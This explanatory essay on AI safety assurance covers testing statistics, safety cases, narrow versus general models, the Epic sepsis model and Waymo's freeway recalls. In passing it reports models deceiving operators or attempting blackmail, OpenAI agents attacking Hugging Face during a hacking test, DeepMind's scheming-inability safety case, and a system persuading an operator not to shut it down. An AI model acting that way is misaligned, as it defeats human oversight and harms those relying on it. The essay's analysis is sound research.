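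Safety cases can also become mere paperwork, as an official review found after Britain lost a Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Habli and colleagues support safety cases but accept that there is little robust evidence that requiring them makes industries safer.

A safety case applies to the system that the engineers examined, so changing that system may require new evidence. The makers of IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, later developed a version for a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one photograph of each eye instead of two and captures less of the retina. The company tested the new version in a separate trial at eight clinics in 2023, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

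More evidence has been published since the original trial. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used the program, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial in which an autonomous AI test raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. It also reports that EyeArt, a rival program, had a sensitivity of 95.7% across 30,405 screening episodes in England. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reports three trials of another program, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients.

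### How many tests are enough?

IDx-DR caught all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form of the disease. That sounds reassuring, but 16 is a small number. The crossword editor's calculation gives the 95% upper bound on $p$, the chance of a miss, after $n$ independent patients without one:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation works best when $n$ is large. For 16 patients the exact bound is 17%, so the program might still miss one such patient in six.

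Lower failure rates take many more trials to demonstrate. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 in all if one failure occurs.

Testing on this scale is possible for some software but not for the most critical. Engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, which by the same formula would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, to demonstrate. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take more than three centuries. Prompted by a requirement of this kind, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered statistical models of how software improves as engineers fix faults, models of a system's structure, and arguments from good engineering practice. They concluded that even a combination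 of these alternatives could not demonstrate such reliability for complex software. This problem remains even when a system has a single, well-defined purpose.

Aircraft software nevertheless has a very good record. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers study its design and construction until they have good reason to think it contains no serious faults. If they are 95% confident of this before testing, then $n$ hours without failure can justify expecting about $10n$ more failure-free hours. The initial evidence also doesn't have to cover the fleet's whole life. Only a few aircraft fly in the first year, so 10,000 hours of testing might support a claim about their 100,000 hours of flight. Experience from that year then supports claims about the next.

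This approach is much harder to use with a neural network, because nobody understands how one works well enough to be that confident before testing. A purpose-built network is therefore easiest to justify where its users can tolerate a fairly high failure rate, as in eye screening, or where a conventional guard can catch its mistakes.

The $3/n$ rule also assumes that testers draw their cases at random from the mix the system will handle in use, which engineers call its operational profile. Suppose a medical chat program gives dangerous advice on one in ten questions about drug interactions and makes no other mistakes. If only one test question in 10,000 concerns interactions, the program fails once in 100,000 questions, and there is a 74% chance that a test of 30,000 questions will show no failures. The testers would then report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. In a hospital pharmacy where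 one question in five concerns interactions, the same program would fail once in 50 questions.

Abràmoff and colleagues could approximate the right mix of patients by recruiting them in the kind of clinic that would use the program. The developer of a general-purpose model has no single mix of requests to copy. It could sample past conversations, but people ask for different things as a model improves, and someone who wants to misuse the model will choose the requests most likely to work. More tests do not solve this, because the result still applies only to the mix the testers sampled.

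### Putting a general model in a fixed setting

A hospital or bank that uses a general model for one job can recover much of this missing information by describing its users, their requests and the likely hazards. It can also restrict the model. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a medical advice system doesn't need its language model to explain how to make chemical weapons, so its developers can block such requests.

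Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several further safeguards. A bank could repeat each loan decision with the applicant's race or gender changed and see whether the answer changes. A developer could make the model work from approved documents, though the system might retrieve the wrong ones. If the model writes a plan or a computer program, conventional software may be able to check the result. People can also review the output, but reviewers tend either to ignore an automated system or to trust it completely. They expect these measures to provide modest assurance at best.

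Some of their pessimism comes from the view that language models have no real model of the world, which is harder to maintain now that the models are much more capable. Another of their arguments doesn't depend on capability. A chat model asked to rewrite an essay may lack the context to distinguish a non-native speaker from a plagiarist. In a fixed setting, the developer can often supply that context.

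Habli and colleagues propose a safety argument with three levels. The top level is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. The second covers the whole system in its setting, including the staff and any backups, and the third covers each AI model. For a purpose-built model, developers trace the hazards through to requirements for training data and test results. For a general model, they also use evaluations and attempts to break its safeguards to argue that its dangerous capabilities are absent or under control. A product built on a general model may need both kinds of argument. Using a general model in only one setting doesn't remove the need for capability elicitation, because some abilities, such as hiding behaviour from testers, are a concern wherever people use the model.

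Another difficulty is that the company that builds the product usually didn't build the model. Car standards let engineers analyse a part before they know which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues found this hard even for an electric motor, because a carmaker might put one on the rear axle or one on each wheel. A language model has far more possible uses. Traditional safety analysis also relies on seeing how a part was designed, which customers of a closed model can't do. *What's Your Context*, an earlier paper by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), covers this situation, using examples such as clinical chat assistants and driverless cars that explain their decisions. It warns that general models can be too complex for methods designed for one context.

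In their 2026 paper, Feakins and colleagues apply the older methods to the general model itself. They criticise existing safety cases for advanced AI because most concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, whereas their own outline starts with the training data. To reduce the risk of a model helping with chemical or biological weapons, for example, developers would consider what it learned in training, teach it to refuse harmful requests, and add further safeguards. A named "risk owner" would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

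This gives developers more chances to reduce a hazard than a test before release does. But the main claim in the outline is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Because that claim doesn't specify a group of users, a setting or an acceptable failure rate, nobody could test it as Abràmoff and colleagues tested theirs. Feakins and colleagues also recognise that ordinary risk calculations do not work if a model has even a tiny chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because the severity is effectively infinite. They fall back on making the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which leaves the risk owner to judge how much further effort would be worthwhile.

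Few worked examples exist so far, and Habli and colleagues call for more case studies of real AI systems. Alexander (2026) warns in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* that making a general model suitable for a risky job may take as much work as building custom software, and that a use that seemed to work in a prototype may turn out not to be viable. For direct control of medical treatment or a car, Alexander recommends laboratory research, shared industry standards and new methods of safety analysis before anyone tries it.

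## Why do some researchers want narrow systems instead, and what is the reply?

If making a general model suitable for a risky job takes as much work as building custom software, a developer may as well build the custom software. Some researchers go further and argue that the AI industry should put narrow systems first. Their reasons are that nobody can call a model safe without knowing how people will use it, that nobody can properly test a system meant for every task, and that narrow systems are easier to control. Writers often treat these as one argument, but each reason has its own premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

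### Safety in a particular setting

The argument from assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe, goes like this:

1. A system is safe or unsafe only in a given use, measured against an agreed limit on risk.
2. A test of general capabilities specifies neither the use nor the limit.
3. Such a test therefore can't show that a system is safe.

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, compare the problem to type certification in aviation. A regulator approves a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, and there is no standard assessment for vehicles in general. They think it is a mistake to test a model on puzzles and infer from the results how well it would gather intelligence or choose military targets.

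The first premise has wide support. Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop defined safety in different ways but agreed that it depends on context, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). For example, a robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of somebody who needs assistance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) calls safety an "emergent" property, which is much easier to describe for a whole system than for its parts.

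In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology adds that a reliable model isn't necessarily safe. Dobbe gives the example of facial recognition, which becomes more dangerous as it gets more accurate if the people using it want to persecute a group. A weather model, by contrast, can be wrong fairly often without endangering aircraft, because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

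Khlaaf and Myers West are most concerned about military use. They report that Israel's military has used general models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, despite evidence that such models were inaccurate in Arabic. The results may feed into other programs that help identify targets, so errors can accumulate. If three programs run in sequence, each is right 90% of the time, and each needs correct input from the one before, the final answer is right only about 73% of the time, which a benchmark score for the first program wouldn't show.

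However, another of their examples from Gaza is a narrow program. It used data from nearby phone towers to estimate how many civilians an attack might affect, but didn't account for phones that were switched off or children who didn't have one. Despite its single purpose, the program relied on a bad assumption about the people it was counting. The assurance argument is therefore a reason to assess every system in its setting, and doesn't automatically favor narrow ones.

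Khlaaf has doubts about narrow systems too. In an interview with Weihe, *AI algorithms are unsuitable for safety-critical applications*, Khlaaf said that AI algorithms in general are too inaccurate for safety-critical uses that demand precision. That seems too sweeping if safety depends on the setting, since a miss rate like IDx-DR's may be acceptable in eye screening but not in a reactor's shutdown system.

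The weak point in the argument is its conclusion, because a capability test can sometimes support a claim about every setting. If testers could establish that a model can't write a working attack program, whatever tools people give it, nobody would have to study banks, hospitals or criminals' flats separately for that hazard. A good score doesn't support such a broad claim. A model that passes a medical exam may still be unsafe in a clinic where the staff trust it too much.

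OpenAI's researchers relied on this kind of reasoning when they tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss, since a stated purpose would have restrained only people willing to respect it. METR's study of rogue deployments examined a danger that doesn't require a malicious user, because the agents had ordinary jobs such as writing software.

This reply works only for harms that require unusual ability, and only as far as the testers' tools and methods match what other people will have. It doesn't address harms such as wrong advice about a drug, which a weak model may cause more often than a strong one. Greater capability can make a model safer for a pharmacist to use while also increasing the harm an attacker could do with it.

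Khlaaf and Myers West accept part of the reply, writing that applying systematic safety thinking to capability evaluations can be constructive. But they don't regard a capability as a hazard in the engineering sense, and they point out that people worried about the misuse of new technology long before AI, in fields such as nuclear proliferation and computer crime. Part of the disagreement is over which problems the word "safety" covers. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on how to translate such terms into Chinese, defines engineering safety as covering both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which would make some misuse the safety engineer's responsibility.

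Khlaaf and Myers West warn that an official who reads an AI company's "safety case" may assume that the system meets military standards when it doesn't. They also object to claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", because companies don't define the phrase or say what probability they would accept. Better elicitation wouldn't fix that, because a developer can measure a model's hacking skill thoroughly and still have no agreed limit to compare it with.

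### Systems with no fixed scope

Dobbe also objects to general models because of what the safety engineer Nancy Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can attempt, but a programmer can nearly always add another function, so the limit becomes how much complexity people can understand. When something goes wrong, commercial pressure encourages developers to add a patch instead of reconsidering the design, as they should. In Leveson's view, the most serious trouble comes when no one knows what a program is meant to do, or even what it must avoid doing.

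Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) had already described large language models as "unsafe by design", and the 2025 paper calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron. Dobbe also expects trouble from the usual arrangement, in which one company makes a model and others build products on it, because it puts more distance between the programmers and the people who understand the hospital or factory where the product will be used.

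Companies try to compensate by training models on human ratings of their answers. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) argues that choices about the model alone can't make a system safe, because safety also depends on the people it affects and the institutions around it.

Nobody fully understands how a narrow neural network works either, so only part of the curse is specific to general models. IDx-DR's developers couldn't explain every calculation in the program, but they could state what it was supposed to do. Dobbe's practical advice is milder than the word "oxymoron" suggests. Dobbe thinks a simpler model or a solution without AI, which engineers can analyse properly, may be the more logical choice for many safety-critical jobs.

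Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres apply a similar argument to the whole project of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their 2024 paper of the same name. They argue that designing a suitable test requires knowing what a system should and should not be used for, so nobody can design suitable tests for a system meant to perform any task. They call such systems "unscoped and thus unsafe" and want developers to build well-defined, well-scoped ones instead. They add that training datasets have grown so large that developers are less likely to document or understand the data.

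The more uses a model has, the more trials it takes to test. Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tries at a single use takes 30,000 trials without a failure. If the model has 100 different uses, showing this for each one takes three million. The testers would still not know how often the model fails at any other use.

Gebru and Torres also trace the pursuit of AGI to a set of ideologies, which they call by the acronym "TESCREAL" and link to the eugenics movement. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. The argument about scope doesn't depend on this dispute, because the builders' beliefs don't change how hard a system is to test.

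One answer is that testers can write down what a system must not do without listing everything it may do. "Must not help anyone make a nerve agent" is a testable requirement for a chat model, whatever else people use it for, such as writing poems or calculating taxes. Companies' tests of dangerous capabilities work roughly like this. But the people who write the list have to know which outcomes to forbid, and Feakins and colleagues say it is unclear which hazardous events a developer of advanced AI should look for. For instance, researchers agree that giving a system the wrong goal can be a hazard, but they disagree about whether it is one only when the system is also superintelligent and scheming.

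Another answer is that general models already exist. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about what companies should have built, people can download powerful general models today, and somebody has to find out what those models can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) focuses on general-purpose systems. It says that developers are working hard on more powerful agents, whose growing use brings major new risks and opportunities. It also says that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety, so its position is closer to Dobbe's than the talk of an oxymoron might suggest.

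Defenders of general models can also point out that much of these models' value comes from uses nobody listed in advance. If Google had allowed only the uses it had specified and tested, Ayhan and colleagues might not have discovered how well Gemini 1.5 Pro could grade eye photographs.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing a method, such as the language model, from developing products with it and from adopting those products. This distinction suggests a compromise, though they don't spell it out. Developers could leave a model's scope open while they explore what it can do, then fix the scope of each risky product before anyone relies on it. The weakness is that a general chat model is already a product, so a patient can ask it about a dose even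 though no engineer has analysed that use.

### Which systems can people control?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a different case, which concerns how systems behave and not how well people can test them. In 2025 Marcus argued in *The New York Times* that the industry should concentrate on "narrow, specialized A.I. tools engineered for particular problems". Marcus, in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, reproduces the central passage. Goforth, in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, quotes the part about safety, which amounts to this argument:

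1. Developers can't guarantee that generative AI will follow its safety instructions, and in some studies it has deceived its operators or attempted blackmail.
2. Specialised systems work within much narrower limits, so they won't misbehave in these ways.
3. Developers should therefore stop using general models for everything.

Marcus mentions Waymo's driverless cars and AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is the more convincing example because it takes in a description of a molecule and returns a predicted structure, so it can't threaten anybody. A Waymo car can't blackmail anyone either, but it can hurt people by misjudging a situation on the road. The second premise is about deception and disobedience, so it doesn't cover ordinary accidents like these.

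The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports the first premise, and a program that could only grade eye photographs could not have carried it out. But the agents were taking a hacking test with weakened safeguards, so the incident doesn't show how often a general model would cause trouble in office work.

Marcus objects to large language models, not to generality as such. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he said that people can't really align these models, meaning make them reliably do what people intend, but he was more hopeful about AGI. Someone who shares this view might accept a general system built by a different method, and should be wary of a narrow product that contains a language model.

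In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for "Tool AI", AI that people can use and control and that doesn't replace them. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. He would allow AlphaGo, which is highly capable but only plays the board game Go, and a small language model, which is general but neither autonomous nor especially capable. He would also allow general systems at human level and powerful "oracles" that only answer questions, but not systems that have all three properties to a high degree.

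A tool in Aguirre's sense doesn't have to be narrow, but it needs a guarantee that limits whatever it does by itself. Aguirre defines a guarantee as the probability of some event, together with a reason to believe that probability. This is close to what safety engineers want, and testing alone often can't supply it.

Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof can do better, an idea also associated with the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Programmers would design a system so that they could prove it has a certain property, such as always allowing a person to shut it down. In 2025 Aguirre wrote that such proofs were possible for short programs and simple properties, and that he expected AI to extend them to much larger programs. AI systems have since become very good at writing computer-checked proofs. The harder part may be stating what to prove. A proof that the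 off switch works doesn't rule out a system that persuades its operator not to press it. Ruling that out would require a mathematical definition of persuasion.

An older version of the idea doesn't require anyone to give up superhuman performance. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that researchers could think of advanced AI as a growing collection of services that perform tasks, and that they were wrong to picture it as a single mind pursuing goals. Shah (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives language translation and medical diagnosis as examples of these bounded services. In a passage quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, Drexler described agents as one kind of product that AI developers might offer, "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress in themselves".

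If Drexler was right, people could have very capable AI without handing control to an agent. But someone could combine services that each have a bounded task, such as finding flaws in software, writing programs or planning projects, into a system that attacks computer networks. Aguirre also favours composite systems, in which people can monitor how the parts work together. Finding out what such a combination could do requires building it and trying to get its best performance, which is capability elicitation again.

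Narrow tools also do little to stop a person who wants to cause harm. A program that finds software flaws for defenders can do the same for attackers. Scott Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, thought that services might be safer and more controllable than agents, but still worried about malicious users. Aguirre makes a similar admission, comparing an uncontrolled AI to a pet tiger and a tool to a chainsaw, which isn't "inherently unsafe" but can still be dangerous. Powerful tools might give one person the abilities of a hired team of chemists, so Aguirre wants strict limits on which tools developers release for anyone to modify.

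Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping control of AI doesn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, with people and organisations mostly in charge and more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI. On this view, a company can control a general system much as it controls other powerful technology. They present this as a worldview and a median forecast, and accept that they could be wrong. Slow change would give institutions time to learn, but a company can't use the forecast to work out what an agent already running on its servers can do.

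### Fitness for a use and potential for harm

The two approaches would exclude each other only if they were competing to answer the same question. Mostly they aren't. Trials in a stated setting reveal whether a system is fit for its job. Capability elicitation estimates what a person could make a model do, or what a model could do against its owner's wishes. Suppose a hospital wants to use a general model to advise its pharmacists about drug interactions:

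| Claim | Trial in the hospital | Capability elicitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant rarely gives pharmacists dangerous advice | The main evidence | Little help, because a model's best performance isn't its usual one |
| Pharmacists notice its mistakes | The main evidence | No evidence |
| A stranger who gets hold of the model can't use it to make a weapon | No evidence | The main evidence |
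| The model couldn't tamper with patient records unnoticed | Weak evidence, since it may have no reason to try during the trial | Useful if testers reproduce the hospital's software and monitoring |

A model could pass the trial and still be dangerous to release, or it could be useless to a pharmacist even though a thief could do no harm with it. The last claim needs both kinds of work, because what a model can do without being caught depends on its skill and on who is monitoring it.

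*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against their developers' wishes. The company considered three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. The review found that the company had described the models and the tests but not a particular system in which the models would be used, so it was unclear what the safety case covered. The safety case also lacked a structured record of each hazard's causes and consequences, an argument that the list of threats was complete, and a target for acceptable risk.

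The review recommends that a safety case state when it stops applying, rather than concluding that capability tests are worthless. The stated conditions would include the model version, the setting and the level of capability, so an inability argument could expire in a predictable way. If a company gave the model new tools or replaced it with a stronger version, the old result would no longer count until testers had repeated the work.

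*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes operational design domains for general models as well as for machines such as cars. For the pharmacists' assistant, the domain might specify which staff can use it, which drugs it covers and which records it can read. Engineers could then work out when the model is likely to stop behaving as intended or escape the limits they set.

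The combination has practical problems. A hospital usually rents its model from another company, which may change it without notice, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns. The makers of IDx-DR froze their software before the trial, but the hospital may not be able to freeze the model. Most standards for managing AI risk also date from before general models became common. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that they were written mainly for narrow systems and begin with the intended use. Current practice for advanced models, they find, often doesn't fit these standards and may undermine them. They treat these as problems for developers, regulators and standards bodies to solve, and don't conclude that general models are unmanageable.

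Researchers still disagree about what to do before anyone knows how people will use a model. A company that releases a general model based on capability tests accepts that it can't assess most uses in advance. Dobbe, Gebru and Torres think that is a reason not to depend on such a model where mistakes could kill people, or not to build it at all. Testing can't determine how much of this uncertainty the public should accept in return for the benefits. Companies now write most of their own capability thresholds, but Khlaaf and Myers West want legislatures, courts and civil society to help set the limits.

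## Are narrow systems safer in practice?

Dobbe, Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems with one well-defined job, at least where mistakes could kill people. Hospitals and taxi companies already run many such systems, so their record is a way to test this advice. A narrow system can cause harm by doing its job badly or by doing it well for somebody who means harm. A trial in the intended use, like the one for IDx-DR, does not reveal the second risk.

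### A sepsis alarm that missed two cases in three

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is often hard to confirm early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software to more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn doctors, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Its only function is to score a patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, which it does every 15 minutes using the patient's record.

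Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at Michigan's university hospital. They measured an AUC of 0.63. They also calculated what would happen if the hospital set the alarm at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range.

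| Hospital stays | Alert | No alert | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| Without sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. It caught 843 cases, but only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap between the two AUC figures to different definitions of sepsis and its onset. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to the government's and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong under its own definitions. In safety engineering terms, the model passed verification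 but failed validation, because it predicted what its developers had specified, which wasn't what hospitals needed.

A later analysis suggests that the sepsis model was partly relying on doctors' suspicions. When researchers used only data from before patients had received any tests or treatment, the model predicted sepsis no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). One of its inputs was whether the patient was getting antibiotics, which doctors often give because they suspect an infection.

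Epic objected that the 2021 study had ignored the tuning a hospital does before relying on the model, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A different alarm threshold would have changed the counts in the table but not the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

Michigan could still have been an unusual hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. But *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with a combined 922,754 cases and got an AUC of 0.65, close to Michigan's result. Results varied widely between hospitals, so the average is a poor guide to how well the model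 works at any one of them.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a rebuilt model that addresses some of these faults and lets each hospital retrain it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the new model over 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. This time the outside result agreed with Epic's reported AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version beat the old one at every site. The researchers then set the alarm at each site to catch 60% of cases.

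| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of alerts that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital can't reuse another hospital's threshold, and roughly three-quarters or more of the alerts are still false. The table also overstates the model's performance. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

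Measured performance also depends on how researchers count predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, reports an AUC of 0.86 for the new version when each patient counts once and 0.62 when each prediction counts separately. The first method can credit the model for one high score at any point in a stay, so the second figure is more useful to a nurse looking at the latest score.

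So the narrow system improved, and people could tell because its task stayed the same. But organisations were slow to adopt the new version, and more than 100 were still using the original in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Wong and colleagues also did not test whether the new version reduces deaths.

### Recalls of medical AI

Recalls provide a broader record for FDA-authorised AI devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 of these devices and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation.

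By that count, about 6% of the devices have had a recall. The figure is hard to interpret as a measure of safety because many of the devices were new, a recall can concern a small software fault, and a manufacturer that doesn't look for errors won't find a reason for a recall. The speed of the recalls is more informative, since it suggests that much of the testing happened after patients were already using the devices.

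### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. The cars do all the driving, but only under conditions the company has approved.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. This is 82% fewer, or 841 crashes avoided. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 estimated for human drivers over the same distance.

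Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%, so the conclusion would still hold. The human rate also includes drunk and tired drivers. Comparing against only sober, attentive drivers would be a harder test, but Waymo points out that nobody knows how many miles they drive.

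The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of crash reports from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts only crashes serious enough that a person would normally have called the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. One bias in Waymo's favour is that its cars often drive empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes.

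This is strong evidence for city streets, and much more than most narrow systems have. It doesn't cover freeways, where about 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Waymo's figures for human drivers exclude freeways, and its driverless cars did not use them during the period IIHS studied.

### What the operating domain did on the freeway

Waymo expanded its service onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, suggests that the cars either failed to recognise the construction zones or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The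 second cause would fit the kind of accident that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, in which two sensible functions interact badly.

Waymo stopped driving on freeways, updated the software and began to return on 25 June. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones, prioritise them over other hazards and slow down inside them. But *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic in San Francisco.

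California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that incidents in construction zones on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, and paused freeway rides in its other markets. It must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the restriction is lifted, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

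A limit on where a car may drive works only if the car can detect when it has reached the limit. A map is enough to keep it off roads the company has excluded, but a lane that a road crew closed an hour ago is still inside the permitted area on the map, so the car has to detect the cones. The safety that an operating domain provides therefore depends partly on perception, which a neural network may get wrong.

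The domain was more useful once people knew about the hazard, because the regulator could close the freeways to Waymo without closing the city streets, where the evidence of safety was good. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an earlier problem with floods, in which cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Waymo had similarly tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix.

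| Recall report | What the cars might do | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Set off again while a school bus was still signalling them to stop | Software update |
| May 2026 | Fail to stop for a flooded lane on a faster road | Tighter weather limits and new maps, until a full fix was ready |
| July 2026 | Drive at speed into a freeway construction zone | Freeway pause, then a software update |
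| November 2026 | Enter a closed freeway lane | Second freeway pause |
| November 2026 | Fail to stay stopped for a police officer's hand signals | Recall of the driverless fleet |

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the two November recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Waymo's recall record and its 82% reduction in injury crashes measure different things. A car that drives through a construction site without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash count, but regulators treat the behavior as a defect because the next car to do it might hit a worker.

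The incidents also came in clusters, with seven cars making the same mistake on one day in May and three on one day in November. Cars that run the same software are likely to fail together, whereas a human driver may read a set of cones correctly even if the driver ahead misreads them. The $3/n$ rule assumes independent trials, so it can overstate the evidence that a million miles from one fleet on familiar roads provides about an unfamiliar hazard.

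### When the tool works and the user means harm

The systems discussed so far did their jobs imperfectly. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a different problem. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company where some of these researchers worked, used a model to propose molecules for new medicines. The model predicted how toxic each molecule would be so that chemists could avoid the dangerous ones. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers used the model to search for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 that met their criteria, including known nerve agents and unfamiliar molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

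The researchers made none of the molecules, so nobody knows how many of the predictions were right. Turning a list of molecules into a weapon also takes skill, equipment and ingredients that governments control. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how much the model would have helped a real attacker.

The case shows how little protection a stated purpose gives. The model could help chemists avoid poisons only because it could predict which molecules were poisonous, so its developers couldn't have removed that ability without making it worse at finding medicines. A validation study would have missed this risk too. Comparing the toxicity predictions with laboratory measurements is a good way to test whether the model is fit for its purpose, but more accurate predictions would also make it more useful to a poisoner.

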